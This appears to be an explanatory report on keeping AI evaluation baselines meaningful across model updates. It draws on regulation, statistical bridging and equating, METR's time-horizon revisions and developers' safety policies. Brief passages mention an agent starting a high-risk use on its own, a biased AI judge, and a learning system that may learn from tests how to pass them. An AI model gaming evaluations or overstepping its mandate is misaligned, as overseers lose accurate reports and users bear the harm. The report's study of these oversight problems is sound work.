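A company that modifies someone else's model can also take on duties. Under Commission guidelines that Schnurr cites, the company may become the provider of a new general-purpose model if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Training a support assistant on old customer conversations would probably not change the model that much.

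### What each regime fixes

| Regime | Fixed in advance | Can change without new review | What triggers new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | A list of changes, a procedure for making them and pass marks | Anything on the list that follows the procedure and passes | A significant change is not on the list, or the manufacturer departs from the procedure |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The intended purpose, the legal requirements and any changes the provider declared | Declared changes, and others that leave compliance and purpose intact | An undeclared change affects compliance or purpose |
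| EU code, general-purpose models | A procedure for assessing risk and deciding whether it is acceptable | Behaviour and capability, while the case for accepting the risk holds | Something materially weakens that case |

None of these regimes requires a score for every future version. The FDA comes closest to fixing behaviour, because a pass mark such as "sensitivity within 2 points of the original" limits what any approved update can do. The AI Act focuses more on the system's purpose, and the code focuses more on the developer's reasoning about risk. The FDA also checks the tests and pass marks before the manufacturer uses them, whereas developers under the code set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

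### Can the method work for general-purpose models?

Copying the FDA's approach makes the most sense for products with a defined job. The support company could write a plan that lets it replace the underlying model whenever a new one meets the plan's conditions for refusing improper requests and serving entitled customers. It would compare each new model with both version 1 and the current version, using requests it had never shared with the model's developer. Adding a refund tool would fall outside the plan and need new approval.

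Even at a narrow task, an AI agent can perform well in one setting and badly in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. After a poor start, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Anyone who approves an agent based on one trial could miss such failures. The FDA's method partly addresses this problem by recommending test data from several sites, generally different from those that supplied the training data.

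The first objection concerns who controls the update. A device manufacturer usually trains its own model and can describe its data and retraining methods to the FDA. The support company buys its model and may know little about either. It also depends on the supplier to keep the old model available, as it does for a rollback. If the supplier withdraws version 2 while version 3 is still failing the company's tests, the company has to break its plan or switch the assistant off.

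A general-purpose model has no single purpose against which to judge a change. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees an AI assistant. Staff in the personnel department start using it to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates, so its use may become high-risk without any update or management decision. An agent with access to company systems might even begin a high-risk use by itself while carrying out a broader task. No initial assessment specified what the assistant was for, so the test in Article 3(23) has nothing to compare the new use with.

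Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the AI Act assumes systems with clear boundaries at release, fairly stable risks and well-defined roles for the people responsible, and that these assumptions fit autonomous agents poorly. The FDA's patient monitor shows the difficulty on a small scale, since a single unexpected ability took that update outside its plan. A new general-purpose model may have many abilities that nobody listed. A plan that sent each one back to the regulator would rarely save an application, but ignoring them would miss some of the changes that matter most.

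Trials with real users might reveal such abilities before a full release, and developers often send some customers to a new version to compare it with the old one. For high-risk systems, the AI Act allows real-world testing under conditions that include a testing plan and the participants' consent. Schnurr finds no equivalent provision for general-purpose models, so it is unclear when a trial counts as putting the new version on the market.

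The objections are more serious for the model than for the products built on it. A regulator could approve the support company's plan much as the FDA approves a device manufacturer's, provided the company had a right to keep using the old model for some months after a new one failed. A list of permitted changes to the model itself would soon be out of date, but the developer and the regulator could still agree in advance on a testing procedure that includes a search for new abilities and a rule for how to respond when one is found. The EU code already relies on a procedure rather than a list, but it lacks the FDA's practice of having someone other than the developer approve the pass marks before the results are known.

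## How is a new baseline linked to the old one?

Comparing every version with the original works only while the original remains a sensible standard. Scores on the old test may eventually reach the maximum, the assistant may take on different work, or the supplier may withdraw the model. Suppose the support company has measured refusals with 1,000 single-message requests since version 1. It now wants to use version 4 as its baseline, with a new test in which improper requests appear midway through long tasks. If version 1 scored 95% on the old test and version 4 scores 91% on the new one, the company can't tell from those scores whether customers' data has become safer.

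### Both versions on both tests

The company can find out by running both versions on both tests before it gives anything up. The refusal rates might look like this:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 95% | 82% |
| Version 4 | 97% | 91% |

The new test is harder than the old one, and version 4 does better than version 1 on both. It has improved most on the long tasks, where it now answers 9% of improper requests, down from 18%.

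A full link between two baselines takes six steps:

1. Keep the old system and the old test in working order until the comparison is complete.
2. Run the old and new systems on the same fresh requests.
3. Run several other systems on both the old test and the new one.
4. Use those results to estimate how a score on one test converts into a score on the other.
5. Report how uncertain the conversion is.
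6. Keep the old series, and extend it for as long as the old test remains useful.

A company that replaces its reference version but not its test can leave out steps 3 to 5.

Keeping the old system in working order takes more than a copy of the weights. According to Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, a company restoring an earlier version of an agent may need items such as its configuration, the versions of its tools and interfaces, its routing settings, and a snapshot of its memory if an update has changed how the memory is organised.

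The requests also have to be ones that nobody has used to build or tune the new version. If the company shows its developers which requests version 4 failed and they fix those failures, testing the repaired version requires new requests. Lonkar recommends logging who has seen which test results, because calling questions a "test set" doesn't stop the answers from leaking into development.

### Small losses that add up

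Comparing each version only with the one before lets small losses add up. If each update may lower the refusal rate by up to 2 percentage points, ten updates could take it from 95% to 75%. If every version must instead stay within 2 points of version 1, the rate can't fall below 93%, however many updates there are.

Lonkar's framework, published in November 2026, builds on this idea. It is meant for AI agents that propose changes to their own prompts, memories or tools, but the same tests work for updates that people make. Before testing, the company divides its measures into primary objectives, which the update should improve, and protected capabilities, which it must not damage. The new version must beat the current one on each primary objective by a minimum amount, δ, and stay within a non-inferiority margin, ε, of the fixed reference on each protected capability.

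For example, an update's resolution rate for billing questions might have to be at least 3 percentage points above version 4's, and its refusal rate for improper requests no more than 2 points below version 1's. It passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for each difference is above its limit. If the update neither passes nor clearly fails, Lonkar records the result as inconclusive and the company keeps its current version.

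A fixed reference allows later versions to lose earlier improvements and still pass. Suppose version 1 is the reference and a new version may score up to two percentage points below it. If version 1 refused 95% of improper requests and version 4 refuses 97%, version 5 could drop to 93% and still pass. Making version 4 the reference would raise the minimum to 95%. So a company may have good reason to change its reference even when the old one still runs.

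### Bridge tests and the cumulative bound

Changing the reference could let small losses add up again, because each new reference could be slightly worse than the last. Lonkar therefore requires a bridge test, which compares the proposed reference with the current one on the same protected measure, using fresh requests. The replacement goes ahead only if the evidence shows that the loss is no greater than a tolerance ρ, which the company sets beforehand.

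These tests together limit the total loss since the beginning. Write Q(A) for the true average score of system A on the protected measure, and R₀, R₁, …, R_K for the successive references. If every bridge test reached the right verdict, then

Q(R₁) − Q(R₀) ≥ −ρ₀, Q(R₂) − Q(R₁) ≥ −ρ₁,

and so on up to R_K. A version A that passes its own test against the latest reference also satisfies

Q(A) − Q(R_K) ≥ −ε.

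The total change since the first reference is the sum of all these differences:

Q(A) − Q(R₀) = [Q(A) − Q(R_K)] + [Q(R_K) − Q(R_{K−1})] + … + [Q(R₁) − Q(R₀)].

Each intermediate reference appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Replacing every bracket with its lowest permitted value gives

Q(A) − Q(R₀) ≥ −(ε + ρ₀ + ρ₁ + … + ρ_{K−1}).

With ε at 2 points and two changes of reference at 1 point each, the refusal rate can be at most 4 points below version 1's, however many ordinary updates come in between. But if the company changed its reference after every update, with a tolerance of 2 points each time, the bound after ten updates would be 20 points again. The formula gives the permitted loss, but to keep that loss small, the company still has to change references rarely or set tight tolerances.

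If version 1 still runs, the company can get a better estimate of the loss since version 1 by testing the newest version against it directly. The sum is a worst case, and the actual loss might be close to zero.

The derivation holds only if every bridge test uses the same measure and the same mix of requests. If the first test used single messages and the second used long tasks, the differences would be in different units and their sum would mean little. The bound also covers only the average score, so performance on one kind of request can decline unnoticed unless the company protects that kind separately. Lonkar recommends separate hard limits for rare, severe failures because they barely change an average.

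### How many requests does this take?

To guarantee a bound, the company needs to know how far a test result may lie from the truth. Lonkar uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for independent observations with a fixed range, whatever their distribution. On each request, the new version's score minus the reference's is −1, 0 or 1. With n requests, the true average difference is lower than the measured one by more than

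h = √(2 ln(1/a) / n)

with a probability of at most a. Solving for n with a = 0.05 and h = 0.02 gives

n = 2 ln(20) / 0.02² ≈ 15,000.

Certifying one paired difference to within 2 points at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 requests. Certifying it to within 1 point would take about 60,000.

So many requests are needed mostly because the method assumes almost nothing about the data. If only 4% of requests change outcome between versions, as in the earlier example, the usual approximation gives a sample of about 270, but only about 11 of those would change outcome, too few for the approximation to be reliable. Lonkar mentions bounds that use the observed variance as an alternative. The standard formula for such a bound gives roughly 2,100 requests, which is far more practical than 15,000.

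Several tests need more data than one, because each has its own chance of passing a bad update. Lonkar sets a total error budget α, such as 5%, for the whole history of updates and reference changes. With R measures, the j-th test spends

3α / (π² j² R)

of the budget on sampling error for each measure, and the same amount on errors in the scoring. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares add up to α however many tests follow. A failed test uses up its share too, so a developer can't start again with a full budget by resubmitting the update. But later tests get ever smaller shares and need larger samples.

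Checking for scoring errors takes the most requests. An AI judge may favour the style of a new version, so Lonkar has a trusted procedure, such as human reviewers, check a separate sample of both versions' answers. With three measures and a true score 10 points above the limit, the first test is almost certain to pass with 84,564 requests per measure, of which 67,651 go to the trusted procedure. By the tenth test the total is 158,247. If the true score were only 2 points above the limit, the first test would take about 2.1 million requests per measure, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance from the limit.

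No support company will pay people to label that many answers. The framework is more realistic where software can check the result exactly, for instance by searching each reply for an account number that it should not contain. The calculation then doesn't have to account for the judge's errors.

Lonkar has tested the framework only in simulation. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns had ten candidate updates, about half of them harmful. When the judge overrated the updates' improvement by 25 points, a rule that relied on the judge accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns, while the full method accepted no harmful updates. With 5,000 items in each sample, however, the full method also rejected between a quarter and half of the good updates.

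The conditions were favourable, since good updates improved the primary score by 25 points and the margin on the protected measure was 20 points, ten times what the support company wants. In another simulation, the trusted procedure checked an unrepresentative set of answers, which the judge overrated by only 5 points, and the full method accepted a harmful update in every campaign. No one has yet shown how the framework performs on a real agent, where tasks may depend on one another and requests change from month to month.

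### Converting scores from one test to another

The company uses a bridge test when it changes the reference system. When the test itself changes, it has to convert scores between the old and new versions, much as examiners do for students who sat different papers. Examiners call this method "test equating".

One way is to include some of the old requests in the new test. Suppose version 3 refused 96% of the requests in the old test and version 4 refused 92% of those in the new one. On the 200 requests that appear in both tests, version 3 refused 94% and version 4 refused 95%. Version 4 therefore seems to be about 1 point better, and would probably have scored around 97% on the whole old test. The 5-point gap between that estimate and its 92% on the new test is due to the new test being harder. But 1 point on 200 requests is only two answers, so a usable link needs many more shared requests.

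Shared requests also become less reliable over time. If the developer trained version 4 on similar requests, version 4 will score higher on them than it would from general caution alone. The company would then conclude that the new test is harder than it is, and excuse a low score on it. The company should check whether any shared requests have become much easier relative to the others, and leave those out when linking the baselines.

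The other way to link the baselines is to run the same systems on both tests. Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 on the old test and 30, 40 and 50 on the new one. Each scores 20 points lower on the new test, so a target of 80 on the old test becomes 60 on the new one.

This holds only if later models resemble those three. A model trained on material similar to the old test might score 80 on that test and 45 on the new one. It would then meet the old target but miss the converted one, although neither test had changed. Measurement invariance, discussed earlier, rules this out.

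The conversion is also imprecise because 80 lies outside the range of the three models' old scores. If the best model had scored 53 on the new test instead of 50, the best-fitting line would convert the old 80 to 64 instead of 60. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could change that model's score by at least 3 points about one time in 20. Even if the three models truly lie on a straight line and their old scores contain no error, the converted target has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The company should report it as 60, with a 95% range of about 55 to 65.

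The shape of the line matters even more for high targets. The three models' scores fit an S-shaped curve from item response theory, which assumes a constant difference in difficulty between the tests, almost as well as they fit a straight line. The curve converts the old 80 to about 63. An old target of 98, like the support company's refusal rate, would become 78 on the straight line and about 95.5 on the curve. The three models all score in the middle of the range, so their results can't show which is right. The company would need to test models that score close to 98 on the old test, and could try earlier versions of its own model or the same model with stricter instructions.

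### A scale built from 41 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the measure of AI progress mentioned earlier, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Epoch AI created it because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single benchmark covers the whole period. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index links 41 benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. Other models can therefore connect an early model and a recent one that have no benchmark in common.

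*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, applies the S-shaped capability formula given earlier to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. A program uses the published scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness together. Steepness affects how much a benchmark score changes when a model rises on the index. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but a model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

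The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets a 90% range for its position relative to those two. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about the model's ability.

Under the joint calculation, new results can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, which changes the index values of old models even if nobody has retested them. A plan's target, such as "155 by version 4", is therefore incomplete without the date of the index edition it refers to.

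The method for calculating the index can also change. Epoch AI has switched to a Bayesian model, which Barry, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The formula can never produce exactly 100%, so Epoch AI treats a perfect score as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out that this apparently minor choice affects the results. On its own, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI corresponds to a capability about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, whereas 99% corresponds to about 22.

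A link also depends on how many models have results on both sides. The independent page *Epoch AI* reports that Anthropic has its own version of the index, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic's values aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, even though both use essentially the same formula, because too few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones.

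Building such an index for refusals would require changing the formula to something like the two-sided curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues proposed for propensities.

### METR revises its time horizons

METR's time horizon is probably the best documented case of an evaluator replacing its own baseline. The measure expresses an AI system's ability as the length of task it can handle. METR records or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits the chance of success with the curve

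σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task and β is the slope. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the system can work alone for two hours, since AI systems usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15. METR also revised 53 tasks and moved the tests to different software. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then reran 14 models instead of converting their old scores with a formula, and some of their time horizons changed considerably.

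| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

To double GPT-5's horizon, its successor would need to reach 276 minutes on the old tasks or 428 on the new ones. If someone compared a successor's 276 minutes on the new tasks with GPT-5's result on the old ones, the horizon would seem to have doubled, when on the new tasks alone it had grown by 29%.

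METR checked how much of the change came from the software by running the same models on the same tasks under both systems. On the new tasks, the horizons of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 differed by at most three minutes between the two systems. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, but METR concluded that the choice of tasks and random variation explained most of the change. If METR had changed the tasks and the software together without this check, it couldn't have separated their effects.

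Recent progress looked faster because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. The horizon's estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from about 165 days to 131, which implies growth by a factor of about 6.9 a year instead of 4.6. METR thinks the trend is slightly different because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new estimate was within the old one's margin of error, but that margin allows for a completely new set of tasks, whereas the two sets overlap heavily.

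The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and used those models' old values in both trends. If the new tasks had halved those three values, roughly as they did for the early versions of GPT-4, the doubling time would have been nearer 180 days.

### Later corrections

The calculation changed again on 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a modelling mistake. Its program had penalised steep slopes, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest ones, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR explains that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. METR didn't need to run new tests, because it had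 kept the results of every attempt.

The results for the strongest models still depend on the choice of curve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. If it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the same calculation would have given 9 hours, because the curve would have been steeper. A system can therefore get better at easy tasks and still fall further behind a target for its time horizon. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, would have lowered the 12-hour estimate to just over 7 hours.

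A measurement convention distorts a trend less if it never changes. One of the measure's creators at METR notes that taking the ordinary average of several people's times, instead of the geometric mean, would raise the averages by about 25%. Either method would give almost the same trend if it were used from the beginning, but switching halfway through would look like 25% progress.

In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised individual horizons by 28% to 47%. A target for the growth rate is therefore safer than one for a particular horizon when only the analysis changes. It is less safe when the tasks change, as the fall in doubling time from 165 to 131 days shows.

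Equal steps on the scale may also represent unequal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks with a more flexible method and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

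By February 2026, METR (2026) considered even the enlarged set of tasks nearly saturated. In May, it warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The page shows the old and new series side by side and lists each correction with its date, so a reader can tell which version of the measure a quoted figure came from.

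METR released another revision on 20 November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks of the old kind extend the existing scale, but tasks that require judgement may measure something else. Mixing them in could lower a model's measured horizon when the model hasn't changed, which reporting a separate series for each kind of task would avoid.

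### When the old model is gone

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because some were no longer publicly available. The oldest would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and others had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. METR ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before their provider withdrew them.

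Once a model is no longer available, nobody can run new tests on it. If the support company lost version 1, it could no longer run a bridge test against that version, check how it handles long tasks, or repeat an old measurement to see whether the test conditions had changed. Stored answers would still be useful because a new judge can grade them, but they can't show how version 1 would have behaved with a refund tool it never had.

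The company needs a contractual right to keep using an old model for some months in case a new version fails. It could also use those months to run the old version several times on a large reserve of unused requests, including long tasks, at every reasoning setting it might want to compare later. Future tests could then draw on requests that version 1 has already answered. Because the provider would see the requests, the company would want it to agree not to store them or use them for training.

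A model with downloadable weights can serve as a permanent point of comparison, since no supplier can withdraw it. The model can't replace version 1, but the company could run it alongside each new version it tests. If the model's score changes, the test, the judge or the surrounding software has changed.

Without such preparation, the company has to connect version 1 to version 8 through the versions in between, and each link adds error. If four independent links each have a standard error of 1 point, the chain has a standard error of 2 points. Biases in the same direction add up faster.

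Sometimes even a chain is impossible, because no system has taken both tests and the tests share no questions. The company should then end the old series, start a new one and mark the break. An old target of 98% has no known equivalent on the new test, so the company would have to set a new target by deciding how many leaks it can accept.

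## When should a baseline be reset, and who decides?

Once the support company knows how to link an old baseline to a new one, it still has to decide when to reset. Resetting too readily can hide a bad result, but if the company waits too long, it compares its assistant with a plan that no longer fits. Managers of large projects have faced the same choice for decades, mostly over money and deadlines.

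### How large projects handle it

Many large projects use earned value management, which tracks three amounts. Planned value is the budget for the work that should be finished by now. Earned value is the budget for the work finished so far, and actual cost is what that work cost.

Suppose the support company wants people to label 20,000 test conversations at $10 each, and plans to have half of them done by June. In June, they have labelled 8,000 for $96,000. The planned value is $100,000 and the earned value is $80,000, so the variances are

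schedule: 80,000 − 100,000 = −$20,000

cost: 80,000 − 96,000 = −$16,000.

In *Monitoring performance against the baseline*, Fleming and Koppelman (1995) divide instead of subtracting, so 1.0 means exactly on plan. The project scores 0.8 on schedule and 0.83 on cost. The schedule figure will return to 1.0 once all the work is finished, however late, but the project won't get back the money it has overspent.

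If the company now rewrites the plan to call for 8,000 conversations by June at $12 each, both variances fall to zero, although nobody has labelled another conversation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal spending for Congress, warns against this in *EVM Process*, which describes a "rubber baseline", a budget that managers keep shifting to match what they have spent. The shifting hides problems until they are hard or impossible to fix.

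According to GAO's *Overtarget Baselines and Schedules*, a contractor may also ask to replace a baseline that has become unattainable. As rules of thumb, the contract should be 20% to 85% complete, the remaining work should be likely to exceed its budget by more than 15%, and at least a year of work should be left. The labelling project is 40% complete. At its current rate, the remaining 12,000 conversations will cost $144,000 instead of $120,000, which is 20% over budget. The project would meet these guidelines if it had at least a year of work left, though GAO wrote them for much larger contracts.

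A contractor requesting a new baseline has to explain why the old plan failed and what will prevent a repeat. It also prepares a new estimate of all the remaining work and keeps reporting against the old baseline until the new one takes effect. The government office that runs the programme evaluates the request. If a contractor asks repeatedly, GAO advises investigating the management before approving another baseline.

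GAO's example is the Airborne Laser, a US programme to build an aircraft that could shoot down missiles. Its managers restructured it and replaced its baseline several times from 1996 onwards, mainly because the technology was harder to build and integrate than they had expected. By 2003, the cost of the main contract had grown from about $1 billion to about $2 billion. In that financial year alone, the completed work cost about $242 million more than planned, and the contractor failed to finish another $28 million worth of planned work. The contractor's latest estimate for the total was about $2.1 billion. GAO calculated that the total would probably be $431 million to $943 million higher, or about 20% to 45% above the estimate. The resets hadn't produced a reliable plan, although they didn't cause the overrun. GAO recommended that the agency in charge work out how much confidence the new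 estimate deserved.

The comparison with AI has limits. A project has an agreed end product, so "40% complete" means something, whereas a general-purpose model has no final version. Finished project work, such as a labelled conversation, also mostly stays finished, but a model update can undo good behaviour that an earlier update produced.

The biggest difference is in what should happen when a target can't be met. If a contractor can't build an aircraft for $1 billion, the sponsor has to set a new budget or cancel the project. If no available model can refuse 98% of improper requests, the company can lower the target, but that won't reduce the harm to customers from the extra leaks. It may be better to keep the target and not give the assistant access to account data.

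### What should prompt a review?

A company could reconsider its baseline on a fixed date or in response to an event.

| Trigger | Example for the support assistant | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Six months have passed | Behaviour changes the week after a review |
| New version | The supplier releases version 3 | Memory, tools or filters change within a version |
| Capability threshold | The assistant can complete refunds by itself | It becomes more careless without becoming more capable |
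| Measured drift | More than 5% of test requests change outcome | The test doesn't cover the behaviour that changed |
| Failed assumption | The assistant can now check who is asking | Nobody wrote the assumption down |

Any of these is a good reason for a review, but after the review the company might repair the assistant or change nothing instead of resetting the baseline. This matters most for measured drift. If the refusal rate falls from 97% to 93% and the company makes 93% its new target for that reason alone, it is changing the baseline to fit whatever the assistant does.

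A failed assumption is a better reason to reset the baseline because the company can check it without looking at the score. For example, if the original targets assumed that the assistant couldn't verify callers, that assumption is false once it can, whether the assistant scores 93% or 99%.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to keep estimates of AI risk up to date. Participants did not agree on how often to update them, but generally agreed that substantive changes in the evidence, and not just calendar dates, should prompt updates. Such changes include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, fresh test results and the failure of a core assumption. If only dates prompt updates, an estimate can become outdated when things change quickly, and experts can waste effort checking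 it when nothing has changed. Participants also wanted a record of every assumption, the evidence for it and how confident people are in it, so that whoever maintains the estimate can see which assumptions a new finding undermines.

The workshop was about models of catastrophic risk, but the same reasoning applies to a plan for refusal rates. Scheduled reviews are still useful as a backstop, because someone has to judge whether new evidence is substantive, and a company that fears the result can delay the judgment. The support company could review its baseline after any of the listed events, and every six months if none has occurred.

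### Test results with an expiry date

A test result can also go out of date, even if the target is still right. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change as it learns from users. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them have legitimate reasons. As the assistant learns to satisfy them, it gradually refuses less often, even if nobody attacks it. After six months, the results of its pre-release tests no longer match its behaviour.

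The article proposes that evaluators report a "validity horizon", the period for which a result holds. Regulators could also limit how far a system may move from its tested state and require a new evaluation if it goes further.

A rough horizon for the support assistant is easy to calculate. Suppose tests show that it refuses at least 96% of improper requests, allowing for sampling error, and the company's minimum is 94%. In a sandbox, no copy's refusal rate fell by more than 0.5 points a month. The result is then valid for

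(96 − 94) / 0.5 = 4 months.

After four months, the company needs a new test but not necessarily a new target. That horizon is only as reliable as the estimate of drift, and a new tool or model version would end it immediately. If the model is frozen and has no memory, time alone doesn't make its test results out of date, but customers may start making different requests.

According to the article, nobody has yet developed mature methods for setting such limits. Testing more often isn't a complete solution, because a system that learns from every conversation may also learn from the tests how to pass them.

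### What developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, uses both dates and events as triggers. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

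Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, or if it finds that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish. An update that changed a model's tone or its handling of customers' data would usually not require a separate analysis.

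OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to track capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm, and promises to publish its findings with each frontier model it releases. In May 2026, the company added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit newer laws in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

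Both companies call their main framework a "living document". They commit to a procedure for assessing risk, but keep the right to rewrite the procedure and its thresholds.

### When developers moved their own lines

A change log from Anthropic (2026) gives several examples, including a round of evaluations in 2024 that the company finished three days after its three-month deadline. The company disclosed the delay, said the extra time had produced better evaluations, and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That reason is plausible, but one extra week would have covered the delay.

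The same review found that nobody knew how to meet one of the old policy's requirements, which was to run evaluations with a safety buffer so that a warning would come well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic admitted that its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence, and changed the policy accordingly. That requirement is much closer to what GAO means by an unattainable baseline.

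The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, though it says this situation had not yet arisen.

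The AI commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is on balance better than commitments a company won't keep. But it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

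GovAI's point is a good argument for revising a commitment openly, but an open revision can still harm people who have already acted on the old commitment. The support company would face this problem if a bank had signed a contract because of the company's advertised 98% target. The company could lower the target for new customers, but it would owe the bank notice and perhaps a way out of the contract.

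### A threshold with a fixed reference

The wording of a threshold can matter a lot, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible major cause. Readers of version 3.0 pointed out that "doubling" could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1, in April 2026, specified that it means doubling the speed of progress in overall capabilities. If computing power and better algorithms normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, doubling the speed would make it 81 times as effective, because two years of progress would fit into one.

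Anthropic said the clarification didn't significantly change the substance. But doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the speed of progress, as the policy notes, so the reading Anthropic chose is probably harder to meet.

The threshold is also relative to a fixed reference, the speed of progress before AI contributed significantly to the research. If progress gets 50% faster every year, it passes the threshold after two years, at 2.25 times the original speed. Comparing each year with the one before would always give 1.5, which is below the threshold.

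In November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not the performance of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the policy counts both expected and observed progress.

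This is some evidence against thezvi's prediction in *Anthropic Risk Report* that developers will change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic kept the threshold and declared that it had been crossed. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. A developer that is slow to conclude that a threshold has been crossed can therefore delay its effect without rewriting it.

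Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic postponed the release of a more capable model because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough. The company also limited its own staff's use of the model. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic moved the release date rather than lower its standard, but it sets that standard itself and could still lower it in January.

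### Marking one's own work

A company that misses a target has an interest in deciding that the target was wrong, and this can affect the result even if the company is honest. Suppose the support company has two equally good tests of 1,000 requests each and decides which to trust after seeing both scores. At a refusal rate of 95%, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. If the company always finds reasons to prefer the higher score, its reported rate will be about 0.4 points too high on average. With five tests to choose from, it will be about 0.8 points too high.

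The company can prevent this by writing down the reasons for a reset before it sees any results. It could agree to replace its test if two successive versions score above 99.5%, if the supplier withdraws the reference model, or if more than one in ten test requests is no longer improper under the current rules. No list will cover everything, but when something unforeseen happens, the company can still judge the current version against the old baseline and apply the new one only from the next version. It would then record that version 2 missed its 97% target, with an explanation, even if everyone agreed that the target was wrong.

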